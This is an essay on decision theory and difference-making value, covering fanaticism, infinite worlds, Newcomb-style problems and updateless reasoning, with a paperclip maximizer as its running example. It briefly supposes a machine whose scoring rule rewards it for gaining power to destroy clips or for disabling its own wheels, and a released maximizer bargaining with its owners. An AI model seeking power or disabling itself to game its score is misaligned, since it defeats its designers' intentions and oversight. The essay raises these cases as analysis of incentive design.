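One reason to want a value function that flattens out is that, without one, an agent that maximises expected value accepts what philosophers call *fanaticism*. However large a guaranteed benefit is, and however small the chance of winning a prize, the chance is better than the guarantee if the prize is big enough. In Wilkinson's main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one life, or on research with a minuscule chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. The research has the higher expected value even if its odds of success are one in 10¹⁰⁰.

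Many economists would avoid this result by putting a ceiling on V, so that no prize is large enough to compensate for a sufficiently small probability. But a ceiling usually brings back the problem with the square root, because the value of an extra life depends on how close the rest of the world already is to the ceiling.

Wilkinson uses *stochastic dominance* to argue that everyone who rejects fanaticism has some version of this problem. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some. It is hard to see how anyone could reasonably prefer a dominated option, and ruling out such preferences doesn't presuppose that we should maximise expected value.

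Suppose a safe option adds 1 unit of value and a risky one has a 1 per cent chance of adding 1,000 units. Neither dominates the other, because only the safe option is sure to add at least 1 and only the risky one could add 1,000. Now include the value of everything that happened in ancient Egypt, which the agent does not know and which is independent of the gamble. Pick any level of total value, u. The safe unit is decisive for reaching u only if the background falls short of u by no more than 1. The prize is decisive if the agent wins and the background falls short by no more than 1,000. So the risky option is at least as likely to reach u if

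0.01 × P(background falls short of u by up to 1,000) ≥ P(background falls short of u by up to 1)

Suppose the agent's uncertainty about Egypt follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of 100, which has a sharp peak and tails that shrink by a factor of about 2.7 every 100 units. If u is at the peak, the left side is 0.500 per cent and the right side is 0.498 per cent. The risky option is also ahead at every other level, so it dominates. It would not dominate if the background had a definite minimum, because the safe option would be certain to exceed that minimum by at least 1 and the risky one would not.

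Someone who prefers the safe unit when they know about Egypt must therefore prefer the gamble when they are uncertain enough about Egypt. Wilkinson adds a case about the Indus Valley civilisation, about which we know even less. Suppose a donor knows they would choose the safe option whatever archaeologists discovered there. Stochastic dominance still requires the donor to gamble until the research is done. Wilkinson concludes that it is better to accept fanaticism.

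*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) uses the same mathematics to reach a different view. Tarsney proposes that agents should reject dominated options and that rationality may require little more. He argues that in ordinary cases, uncertainty about the rest of the universe is enough to make the option with the higher expected value dominate. This happens much less readily when the higher expected value depends on a tiny probability, so an agent may refuse the most extreme gambles. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney bases the required uncertainty on how little we know about the number of inhabited planets, and thinks it justifies accepting gambles with odds as long as one in a billion, and probably much longer.

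On Tarsney's view, distant planets affect what we should do even though we cannot affect them. Wilkinson finds this sort of dependence absurd. Tarsney's view is easier to accept for a moderate gamble, because uncertainty about those planets favours the option with the higher expected value, which the agent would also choose if it ignored them and added up value. The Indus Valley case is more troubling, because a principle that requires a donor to act against every conclusion they could reach by learning more needs a better defence than its fit with ordinary choices.

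The opposite position also has problems. If stochastic dominance is true, unaffected events must sometimes change the ranking of two options. Wilkinson's proof of this, which draws on work by Jeffrey Russell, uses the *St Petersburg game*. The game pays 2 clips with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on, so its expected payoff is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. An agent can bet on heads or tails in a coin flip and play this game if the bet wins. The two bets are equally good.

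Now add a distant factory that will make clips only if the coin lands heads, in exactly the number that the game would pay a heads bettor. If the agent bets on heads, half the time there are no clips at all, and otherwise there is twice the usual prize. If it bets on tails, there is always exactly one prize. The chances are:

| Total clips | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
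| Bet on tails | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

and so on for larger totals. Betting on tails is clearly better, since it replaces a half chance of nothing with a half chance of 2 clips. Yet the factory made the same contribution to both bets however the coin landed. The value function here is as separable as it could be. The cancellation fails because the expected background value is infinite, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives no definite answer.

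Wilkinson responds by limiting the principle to backgrounds that are probabilistically independent of the options. This excludes the factory, which depends on the same coin as the bets, and includes ancient Egypt. He argues that however an independent background turned out, we face the same pair of options, with a constant added to every outcome. If one option is better in every such case, it should be better overall.

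But this restricted principle is still very demanding. Wilkinson points out that, together with stochastic dominance, it implies almost all the verdicts of expected value theory. A cautious agent who prefers saving 100 lives for certain to a 50 per cent chance of saving 250 would have to give up that preference. Ignoring what we cannot change seems to simplify a decision, but doing so whenever the background is independent also settles how much risk to take. Anyone who thinks caution about the total can be reasonable should reject the principle and accept that the background sometimes matters.

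### Value that makes no difference to a choice

Suppose V is separable and all the expectations are finite, so the background cancels. An agent with V = f(x) + g(u) will then make the same choice as an agent with V = f(x) between any two actions that do not affect u, and nobody could tell the two agents apart by watching such choices. One could conclude from this that the agents do not really differ, and that the first might as well drop g.

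Wilkinson does not draw this conclusion. He says that it matters morally whether the ancient Egyptians were happy or suffered, even though this should not sway our decisions today. We make the same distinction in everyday life. A woman whose brother is at sea in a storm, out of radio contact, can do nothing for him, but she still hopes that his ship survives and will grieve if it sinks. If she valued nothing beyond her control, news that he had drowned would be no worse to her than news that he was safe, except for its effects on her own life.

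A defender of the scope version might answer that hope and grief exist because they prepare us to act. For example, people who grieve for relatives may take better care of the ones they have left. That could explain why we have these emotions, but the woman is hoping that her brother will live, and her hope would be just as appropriate if she had no other relatives. A paperclip maximizer may have no emotions, but its designers can, without contradiction, write a value function that ranks outcomes it will never be able to choose between.

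The difference between the two agents can also affect their later choices. Suppose the vault contains 1,000 clips that will rust away within ten years, and the agent could use the material for 10 clips to build a rocket. Launching the rocket wouldn't save any clips by itself, but it would let the agent rescue them later. An agent that counts only what its next action affects directly has no reason to build the rocket, while one that has always counted the clips in the vault can see that building it would bring a net gain of 990 clips.

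We could fix this by counting the vault as already within the agent's reach, because a sequence of available actions leads there. That definition is better, but it matters how a designer implements it. Suppose the machine recalculates which clips it can affect in each possible future and scores only those. If a vault holds a million safe clips, the machine can then raise its score by almost a million just by acquiring the power to melt them. A rescue robot that loses points for every injured person within its reach could improve its score by disabling its own wheels. Neither machine has such an incentive if its value function counts everything and the parts it can't affect cancel out when it compares actions.

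An agent is also often unsure what it can affect. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a radio signal would reach the distant vault and stop a fire that will otherwise destroy 5,000 clips, and that sending it uses up material for 20 clips. The expected gain is 0.01 × 5,000 − 20 = 30 clips, so the agent should send the signal. To work this out, it must assign a value to the clips in the vault. If the chance were one in a million, the expected gain would be −19.995 clips and the agent should save its material, but it would still have to value the distant clips to find that its influence over them was too small.

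So an agent can reasonably ignore the background once it knows that the background will cancel. But if the agent sets the background's value to zero in advance, it may lose the information it needs to find out whether the background cancels.

### Infinite worlds

The universe may be infinite and may contain infinitely many good lives or paperclips. A maximizer that adds 100 clips to infinitely many still has infinitely many, so by ordinary counting it has achieved nothing. Calculating the difference its action made doesn't help, because the result is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (Tarsney and Wilkinson, 2022) describes how this threatens theories such as total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total welfare. If the total is infinite whatever we do, no option seems better than any other.

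Bostrom called this problem *infinitarian paralysis* in his 2011 paper *Infinite Ethics*. He thought that consequentialists who add up value had to solve it or give up their theory. One possible solution, which he called the *causal approach*, is to count only the value that an agent can causally affect. If the agent can affect only a finite region, the sums are finite again and saving a life makes things better. The causal approach resembles the scope version of the difference-making criterion, but the argument for it is new, since its purpose is to make the arithmetic possible.

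Bostrom thought the causal approach was not enough, because we cannot be certain that our influence is finite, even if it probably is. The speculative research in Wilkinson's example might create infinitely many lives, and an option with any positive probability of infinite value has infinite expected value. Two such options then appear equally good even if one of them also saves a billion lives for certain.

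What counts as influence also matters. The essay *On infinite ethics* distinguishes affecting infinitely many people causally, which would require unusual physics, from affecting them acausally, through correlations with the choices of others. An agent with infinitely many copies of itself across the universe may care about what all of them do, while the causal approach counts only what the agent itself causes.

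A more basic complaint is that the causal approach means abandoning the theory it was meant to save, because consequentialists start from the idea that suffering is bad wherever it happens. Frank Arntzenius remarked in 2014 that limiting ethics to what we can influence suggests a criticism but is not a worked-out view. It provides no way to compare two worlds that differ only in places we cannot reach.

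A rival method handles such comparisons by changing the order of the arithmetic. Instead of adding up the value of each world and then subtracting, we subtract first, location by location, and then add up the differences:

**D(a, b) = Σ [value at location l if a − value at location l if b]**

where the sum runs over all locations l. Suppose there are infinitely many planets with 500 clips each, and the agent adds 20 clips on its own planet. The difference is 20 there and 0 everywhere else, so D = 20. The infinite background has cancelled without anyone having to declare it worthless. If a fire destroys all 500 clips on a planet beyond the agent's reach, D is −500 and the world is worse. On the causal approach, the agent would not count the fire at all.

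The conference abstract *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* describes this family of methods, *expansionism*, as the foremost response to infinite worlds. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan developed it in a 1997 paper. When a and b differ at infinitely many locations, the differences may have no single sum, so expansionist methods compare totals over larger and larger finite collections of locations. Roughly, a is better than b if every finite collection can be expanded until a has the greater total and keeps it however many more locations are added.

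This test often gives no answer unless the locations have a natural order. Suppose an action adds 2 clips on every odd-numbered planet in an infinite row and removes 1 from every even-numbered planet. If we can count the planets in any order, we can always count enough even-numbered ones to make the total negative, and then enough odd-numbered ones to make it positive again. If we must start at one end and work along the row, each pair of planets adds 1 clip to the total, so the action counts as better. Arntzenius extended this approach to uncertain outcomes by using the expected value at each location.

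It is also unclear what should count as a location. Imagine an infinite row of shelves with one clip on every even-numbered shelf. The agent moves the clip on shelf 2 to shelf 1, the clip on shelf 4 to shelf 2, the clip on shelf 6 to shelf 3, and so on. Now every shelf holds a clip. If we compare shelf by shelf, the agent has improved things enormously, because infinitely many shelves have gained a clip and none has lost one. If we compare clip by clip, nothing has changed, because the agent has neither made nor destroyed any clips.

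The same conflict arises between comparing worlds person by person and comparing them place by place. In a 2021 paper on infinite aggregation, Wilkinson argued for comparing regions of space and time, because comparing person by person leaves too many realistic worlds incomparable. For a paperclip maximizer, comparing by region would make rearranging an infinite warehouse as good as manufacturing infinitely many clips.

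If the agent can move only finitely many clips, the two methods agree, because every shelf that gains a clip corresponds to one that loses a clip. Tarsney and Wilkinson find that under many ways of extending total utilitarianism to infinite worlds, when we can affect only a finite part of the universe, we can reason as if only that part existed. They consider it improbable but possible that our actions have infinite predictable effects, and they regard the problems raised by that possibility as unsolved.

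## Causal, evidential and updateless accounts of what depends on a choice

Which parts of the universe an agent can affect depends on what would be different if it acted otherwise. The formula for the difference an action makes compares two outcomes, but it doesn't specify how to work out either one. This hardly matters in the factory, because every reasonable method gives the same number of clips. In some other cases the methods give different answers, and the rule "only care about what you can make a difference to" gives no definite advice until somebody chooses a method.

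The best-known case is *Newcomb's problem*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent can take box B alone or both box A and box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time puts the million in box B if she expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty if she expects the agent to take both.

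Suppose the predictor is infallible, and somebody takes both boxes and gets $1,000. What would have happened if they had taken only box B? Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, points out that many of us can hear two incompatible answers as true. One is that the predictor would have foreseen it, so they would have got $1 million. The other is that box B was already empty, so they would have got nothing. Taking only box B would have left them $999,000 better off on the first answer and $1,000 worse off on the second.

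Ordinary English usage does not determine what depends on a choice, because people often reason backwards from a supposed action to its causes. In an example from *Two-boxing is irrational*, someone who is obsessive about sleeping for eight hours, and who slept from midnight until eight, can truthfully say that if they had got up at six, they would have gone to bed at ten. Decision theorists therefore stipulate which counterfactuals they mean, and their stipulations differ.

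### What a choice can cause

Causal decision theory adopts the second answer. When a person weighs a major decision, according to Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, it is rational to ask what would happen if they performed each act. The theory weights the value of each outcome by the probability of the corresponding counterfactual:

**U(A) = Σ P(if A were done, outcome O would result) × V(O)**

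These counterfactuals hold fixed everything except the choice and the things it causally influences, including whatever the predictor did yesterday.

The formula works only if there is a fact about what each act would lead to, and sometimes there may not be one. Gallow imagines a terrible bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If nobody tosses the coin, perhaps neither "it would have landed heads" nor "it would have landed tails" is true. Both counterfactuals then have probability zero, so the bet's expected value is zero and it appears harmless.

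David Lewis's version, from 1981, avoids this. He divides the possibilities into *dependency hypotheses*, each of which is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does. With K standing for a dependency hypothesis,

**U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K)**

A dependency hypothesis can specify chances instead of definite results. Under a hypothesis on which the coin would have a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, the bet is worth 0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × (−100) = −$99.50. Brian Skyrms used the same formula but described each K as a full specification of the relevant factors outside the agent's influence. Gallow argues that the two descriptions give the same recommendations under fairly modest assumptions, and that both agree with Gibbard and Harper's formula when there is always a fact about what would happen.

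In Newcomb's problem there are two dependency hypotheses, one on which box B is full and one on which it is empty. Let p be the agent's probability that it is full, and suppose the agent values money in proportion to the amount. Then

U(one box) = p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 0 = 1,000,000p

U(both boxes) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever p is, because the million is background value, like the clips in the distant vault, and cancels out of the comparison.

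Gallow says that causal decision theories tell you "to care only about things you are in a position to causally affect". That is almost exactly the difference-making criterion, but the theories' formula for expected value requires less. In another of Gallow's examples, someone cares only about whether they walk before dinner and whether they get cake or jello afterwards. Dinner is already made, and cake and jello are equally likely. If the walk and the cake are worth 2 each, walking has an expected value of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, and staying at home has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. The cake adds 1 to each total even though the walk cannot affect it. Causal decision theory therefore lets the walker ignore the cake when deciding, but does not require them to be indifferent to it.

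Gallow distinguishes causing an event from influencing whether it happens, and takes causal decision theory to judge acts by their influence. Suppose you want a window broken, and someone else's rock is about to break it. If you throw yours, it will knock the other rock aside and break the window instead. Your throw would cause the breakage, but the window will break whether or not you throw, so you have no reason to throw.

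Even so, causal theorists disagree about how far influence extends. If the laws of nature are deterministic, then for you to have acted differently, it seems that either the distant past or the laws would have had to be different as well. Gallow discusses two bets on a proposition Q, which says that the initial state of the universe and the laws of nature together guarantee that you take bet A:

| | Q is true | Q is false |
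|---|---|---|
| Bet A | win $1 | lose $10 |
| Bet B | win $10 | lose $1 |

Suppose you take bet B, so Q is false and you lose $1. Some philosophers think that if you had taken bet A, the initial state would have been very slightly different and Q would have been true, so choosing B cost you $2. Others hold the past fixed and imagine a tiny violation of the actual laws just before you chose. Q would still have been false, so choosing B saved you $9. Nobody is likely to be offered these bets, but even counting only causal influence doesn't settle whether choosing B left you better or worse off.

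### What a choice is evidence for

Evidential decision theory replaces the counterfactual with an ordinary conditional probability. In the version that Armendt attributes to Richard Jeffrey's work of 1965, the value of an act is

**V(A) = Σ P(C | A) × V(A and C)**

where C ranges over the possible consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the usual definition of the conditional probability P(C | A), which is P(C and A) divided by P(A). The agent in effect asks how good the news would be if it learned that it had performed the act.

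Let q be the predictor's accuracy, the same for both choices. Conditional on taking one box, there is a probability q that box B is full. Conditional on taking both, the probability is 1 − q. So

V(one box) = 1,000,000q

V(both boxes) = 1,001,000(1 − q) + 1,000q = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q

Taking one box has the higher conditional expectation if 2,000,000q > 1,001,000, which means the predictor must be right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent accuracy, the conditional expectation is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. Taking one box rather than both therefore makes a difference of +$979,000 on the evidential theory and −$1,000 on the causal theory.

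The disagreement could arise even with an ordinary predictor, because a friend who knows someone well might predict their choice with better than 50.05 per cent accuracy. The threshold depends on the prizes and equals 1/2 + T/(2M), where T is the amount in box A and M is the amount that may be in box B. If box B held at most $2,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 75 per cent of the time.

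The standard objection to the evidential theory is that an act can be evidence of a bad outcome without causing it. In the *smoking lesion* problem, an imaginary lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99 per cent of them a fatal cancer. Only 1 per cent of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. The evidential theory seems to imply that the agent should not smoke, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. But refraining would not change whether the agent has the lesion. Lewis complained that an agent who reasons this way is managing the news about matters the agent cannot control.

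One reply is that the agent can already feel the urge to smoke. If the lesion affects smoking only through that urge, then once the agent has noticed the urge, smoking provides no further evidence of the lesion. This "tickle defence" lets an evidential theorist smoke, but a version of the theory that uses it also implies taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so it loses the one-box answer that attracted many people to the theory.

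Causal theorists say the same thing about the million as about the lesion. In a letter to Lewis, Stalnaker (1980) considers someone who took both boxes and found only $1,000. If they had taken only one box, it would have been rational to bet on their getting the million. But they had no reason to wish they had taken only one, since they "could have changed only the fair betting odds, not the facts".

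### What depends on a decision procedure

It seems odd to treat the predictor and the lesion alike, because only the predictor studied how the agent would reason. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) build a theory on this contrast. They compare the agent and the predictor's model of the agent to two calculators adding 6,288 and 1,048. If both work properly, both will show 7,336, even if humans built one and aliens built the other on the far side of the universe. Both might also happen to be pink, but replacing one with a green calculator would not change the other's color.

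Yudkowsky and Soares say that both displays *subjunctively depend* on the function that the calculators compute. Causal dependence is a special case, as when a scribe writes down whatever the calculator shows. A functional decision theorist asks what would happen if their own decision procedure had a different output, and lets everything that depends on that output change with it:

**choose the act a that maximises E[V | do(output of this decision procedure = a)]**

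The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and means setting one variable by hand, recalculating everything downstream of it, and leaving everything else unchanged. Causal decision theory sets the physical act in this way. Because the predictor's forecast is downstream of the decision procedure but not of the act, the functional theorist expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both. The functional theorist also chooses to smoke, because the lesion is downstream of neither the procedure nor the act.

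| Theory | What can differ if the agent acts otherwise | Contents of box B | Cancer in the lesion case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Whatever the act causally influences | Fixed | Fixed |
| Evidential | Whatever the act is evidence about | Varies | Varies |
| Functional | Whatever depends on the output of the decision procedure | Varies | Fixed |

Causal, evidential and updateless theories agree whenever an act is correlated only with its effects, so a factory manager doesn't need to choose between them.

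Even a causal decision theorist should see a relevant difference between the predictor and the lesion. Before the predictor makes her forecast, they would accept a binding pledge to take only one box, because the pledge would cause her to fill the box. They would turn down a similar pledge not to smoke, because it would have no effect on the cancer. This difference doesn't show that taking one box is right for somebody who never made the pledge.

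Functional decision theory also has a serious gap. If a procedure outputs "one box" for a given input, it does so by logical necessity. To evaluate taking both boxes, the agent has to suppose that the procedure outputs something else, which is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is 7,337. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from such impossible suppositions, and they assume that the agent has a correct diagram of what depends on what. They regard learning that diagram from observation as perhaps the theory's largest open problem. Although the dependence is easy to work out for identical calculators, the theory doesn't yet provide a way to determine whether one person's choice depends on another's when the two think in only loosely similar ways.

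### Paying for a prize that never comes

Derek Parfit's hitchhiker is dying in the desert, and a driver will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce payment but can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Dying is as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, she knows she has been rescued, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem has to choose without knowing what is in box B. Paying would gain her nothing, so she should keep the money according to both causal and evidential decision theory. The driver can usually tell in advance that she would keep it, and so leaves her in the desert.

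If the driver misjudges 1 per cent of people either way, someone who would pay expects to lose 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990, while someone who would refuse expects to lose 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it is rational to pay. They also conclude that it is rational to take only box B in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz disagrees in his critique *On Functional Decision Theory*. He argues that the agent who sees both boxes is guaranteed $1,000 more by taking both, so that is the rational choice, even though most people who make it find box B empty. On his view, irrational people can end up better off. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what people will do, however they reason, and anyone can take one box.

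*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which the agent is asked to pay without having received anything, unlike the hitchhiker, who has already received her side of the bargain. Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. You did not know about the arrangement in advance, you will never meet Omega again, and paying will change nothing else in reality.

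Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying simply costs $100. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes causal and evidential decision theory as inconsistent over time in this case, because both refuse when Omega asks but would see the value of agreeing beforehand.

Updateless decision theory pays. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm, and to consider the consequences of returning one output instead of another for a given input. Every program that runs the algorithm on that input is affected, and so is every program that runs a logically equivalent one. The physical universe can itself be regarded as such a program. In a later formal statement, McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*,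 has the algorithm evaluate whole policies before it looks at any input. A policy f assigns an output to every possible input, and its value is

**EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)**

where E ranges over the possible histories of the world, U(E) is the value of a history, and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the algorithm implements f. The algorithm finds the best policy and then does whatever that policy prescribes for the input it receives. For Omega's coin, that means handing over the $100.

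Dai's theory has its own version of the difference-making criterion, under which the algorithm can "safely ignore" any program that never runs it on the current input and is logically independent of its output. This holds if the agent's value function is separable, but Dai also allows preferences over whole combinations of histories, which need not be separable.

An agent that pays Omega might care about an outcome it cannot affect, or it might affect that outcome in another sense. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* takes the second view, saying that an updateless agent pays because its decision can influence both the heads branch and the tails branch. This view has some merit, because what Omega would have done on heads depends on what the agent does on tails, and without that dependence the agent would have no reason to pay.

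But the dependence is not enough. Let w be the weight that the agent gives to the heads branch when it decides. Paying is worthwhile if

10,000w − 100(1 − w) > 0

which means w > 100/10,100, or about 1 per cent. The updateless agent keeps w at 0.5. An agent that has seen tails and updated in the usual way has w = 0, and it will refuse even if it fully accepts that Omega's prediction depends on its choice. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that accepts the dependence can expect an actual million. Here it also has to give weight to a possibility that it knows to be false.

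The updateless agent knows how the coin landed. Dai gives the example of an algorithm that has to forecast the colour of each ball drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls. The policy with the best average score forecasts red with a probability equal to the fraction of remaining balls that are red, just as if the algorithm had updated on every draw. Similarly, an updateless agent that had seen tails would bet on tails. The weight w is therefore hard to interpret as a belief. It looks more like a measure of how much the agent cares about what would have happened. The difference-making criterion does not determine how much the agent should care, because it tests only whether an outcome depends on the choice.

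There is a good argument for caring about outcomes in branches that did not occur. Suppose that however the coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and then pays $10,000 if you would also have paid on the other result. People who always pay gain $9,900 with certainty and people who always refuse get nothing, so someone who refuses whenever the benefit seems to lie in the other branch is worse off in every branch. However, if you know you would respond to both requests the same way, paying now is also evidence that you will receive the $10,000 in the actual world. The argument therefore gives weaker support to paying in Nesov's original case, where the actual world contains no prize.

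A commenter on Nesov's post invents "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. If an agent expects in advance to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying Omega is the better policy only if 4,950(1 − p) > 10,000p, or p < 0.33. In practice the chance of meeting either is tiny, but the example shows that an updateless agent's choice depends on the probabilities it started with, including the probabilities of situations it can now rule out.

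*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a less demanding interpretation, in which paying is "cooperating with your past self". Before the toss you would have wanted to promise to pay, and you now act as though you had promised. Another commenter gives an everyday example in which a neighbour, while you are out, spends $100 of his own money on your behalf to buy one of the last two tickets for a $10,000 prize, and picks the wrong one. Some readers thought you owed him the $100, though others replied that you have a friendship to protect with the neighbour but not with Omega. If commitment justifies paying, the agent doesn't have to care about the heads branch for its own sake, but it does have to accept a promise it never made.

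### Copies beyond the agent's reach

Omega's prediction depends on the agent's choice because Omega has worked out what the agent would do. A distant copy of the agent does the same thing simply by making its own decision. Suppose the paperclip agent can make either 20 clips or 15, and an exact copy faces the same choice on a planet that no signal from the agent will ever reach. On the causal theory, choosing 20 makes a difference of 5 clips. On the evidential and functional theories it makes a difference of 10, and with 1,000 copies the figure is 5,005. (With infinitely many copies, the problems of infinite totals return.)

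In this case the copies change only the size of the difference, but in others they can change which act is better. In a *prisoner's dilemma* between psychological twins, each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of the full box, so an evidential theorist cooperates at the same threshold, when the probability that the twins' choices match is above 50.05 per cent. A causal theorist defects, since defecting earns an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does.

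Douglas Hofstadter called cooperation on these grounds *superrationality*. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, combines it with the idea that we live in a very large universe or a multiverse, where other civilisations may reason as we do. If we care about what happens there and take their values into account, it is more likely that some of them take ours into account too.

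For example, suppose a distant agent wants staples as much as the paperclip agent wants clips. Each can either make 100 of its favourite product or compromise by making 80 of each. Let r be the amount by which the paperclip agent's compromise raises the probability that the staple agent compromises. The expected difference in clips is

−20 + 80r

which is positive if r is greater than 1/4. If the two always choose alike, there will be 160 clips rather than 100. Neither has to see what the other did, but each needs some grounds for an estimate of r, and it is hard to see where good estimates would come from for minds that nobody has observed. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists further papers on the subject, now under the name "evidential cooperation in large worlds", but says that it is not currently one of the organisation's research priorities.

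The compromise makes sense only if the paperclip agent values clips it can never causally affect. The scope version gives no value to anything beyond the agent's influence. If influence is read causally, the distant clips are worth nothing and compromising just wastes 20 clips. If it is read evidentially, the distant clips are within the agent's scope, since their number varies with its choice. The two readings therefore differ on what has value as well as on what to do.

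A causal theorist can value the distant clips and still refuse to compromise, on the grounds that the paperclip agent's choice has no effect on the staple agent. Compromising would give up 20 clips and gain only encouraging evidence about what the staple agent does. This reply is stronger here than in Newcomb's problem, where a causal theorist would have wanted to make a binding pledge to take one box before the prediction, because the pledge would have caused the predictor to fill the other box. Even the earliest pledge could not have affected a planet that was always out of reach. So anyone who takes one box only because they would have pledged to do so has no similar reason to cooperate with distant copies.

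Evidential and functional theorists also need a real connection between the choices. If the other player will cooperate whatever happens, r is zero, and all these theories recommend defecting to get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. The same holds for a paperclip maximizer whose owners release it in exchange for a promise to leave them half the world's steel. If they would have released it whether or not it would keep its promise, keeping the promise gives up half the steel and gains no clips. The promise is worth keeping only if the owners understood the machine well enough for their decision to depend on what it would do.

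## Caring about one's own difference rather than the outcome

Once an agent has settled what depends on its choice, it can work out the difference each option makes. On the difference version of the criterion, the agent values that difference. Greaves and colleagues say that someone has *difference-making preferences* if they prefer one option to another just when, and because, taking it makes a better difference. Jon had such a preference when he hoped for the severe landslide, though it did not affect what he did. Difference-making preferences can change an agent's choices, but only if the agent is uncertain what would happen without it and cares about more than the average result.

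### When the two rankings agree

An agent is *risk-neutral* if it ranks options by expected value alone. Let V_a be the value of the outcome if the agent takes option a, and V_b the value if it does nothing. The agent may be uncertain about both. The expected value of a difference is the difference between the expected values, even if the two quantities are correlated, so

**E[V_a − V_b] = E[V_a] − E[V_b]**

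The last term is the same for every option, so it cancels when options are compared, as it did when the results were certain. A risk-neutral agent that values its own difference therefore ranks its options as it would if it valued the outcome. The proof requires a fixed baseline, meaning that E[V_b] is finite and does not depend on the option chosen.

A *risk-averse* agent prefers a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average. We can model this by having the agent apply a curve u, such as the square root in the earlier gamble, before taking the average. An agent averse to risk in the outcome maximises E[u(V_a)], while one averse to risk in its own difference maximises E[u(V_a − V_b)]. The baseline V_b no longer cancels in the second expression because it is inside the curve.

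Whether an agent is averse to risk in its own contribution or in the outcome matters little if it knows what would happen without it. If V_b is certain to be 10, then u(V_a − 10) is a curved function of the outcome, and the agent chooses like one that is averse to risk in the outcome. When V_b is uncertain, the two kinds of aversion can favor different options, because an option can make the outcome more predictable while making the agent's contribution less predictable.

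### A factory with an unreliable power supply

Suppose the electricity grid will supply either the east or the west of a town next week, with equal probability. The paperclip agent's steel is in a factory in the west. If the agent does nothing, the factory will make 10,000 clips if it has power and none if it does not. The agent has three other options:

- **X:** buy a generator, so that the factory makes 10,000 clips either way.
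- **Y:** hire a workshop to bend 4,900 clips by hand, on top of whatever the factory makes.
- **Z:** move the steel to a similar factory in the east, whose staff will also bend 1,000 clips by hand.

The results, in thousands of clips, are below, with the difference from doing nothing in brackets.

| Option | Power in the east | Power in the west | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 5 |
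| X | 10 (+10) | 10 (0) | 10 |
| Y | 4.9 (+4.9) | 14.9 (+4.9) | 9.9 |
| Z | 11 (+11) | 1 (−9) | 6 |

The generator (X) guarantees 10,000 clips, while the workshop (Y) leaves the total uncertain and slightly lower on average. Anyone averse to risk in the number of clips therefore prefers X. But the generator makes a difference only if the west loses power, whereas the workshop adds 4,900 clips whatever happens. With the square root as the curve and clips counted in thousands, X scores 0.5 × √10 ≈ 1.58 and Y scores √4.9 ≈ 2.21, so an agent averse to risk in its own difference prefers Y. Such an agent will tend to undervalue insurance of any kind, since insurance helps only when things go badly.

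Choosing Y is not obviously a mistake, since a gambler who cared only about the number of clips might also choose it for the chance of 14,900. The agent's choice about Z is harder to excuse if it gives losses, relative to doing nothing, twice the weight of gains. In thousands of clips, moving the steel then scores 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 2 × 9 = −3.5, so the agent leaves the steel where it is. It does so even though moving the steel would give it equal chances of 1,000 and 11,000 clips, rather than equal chances of 0 and 10,000.

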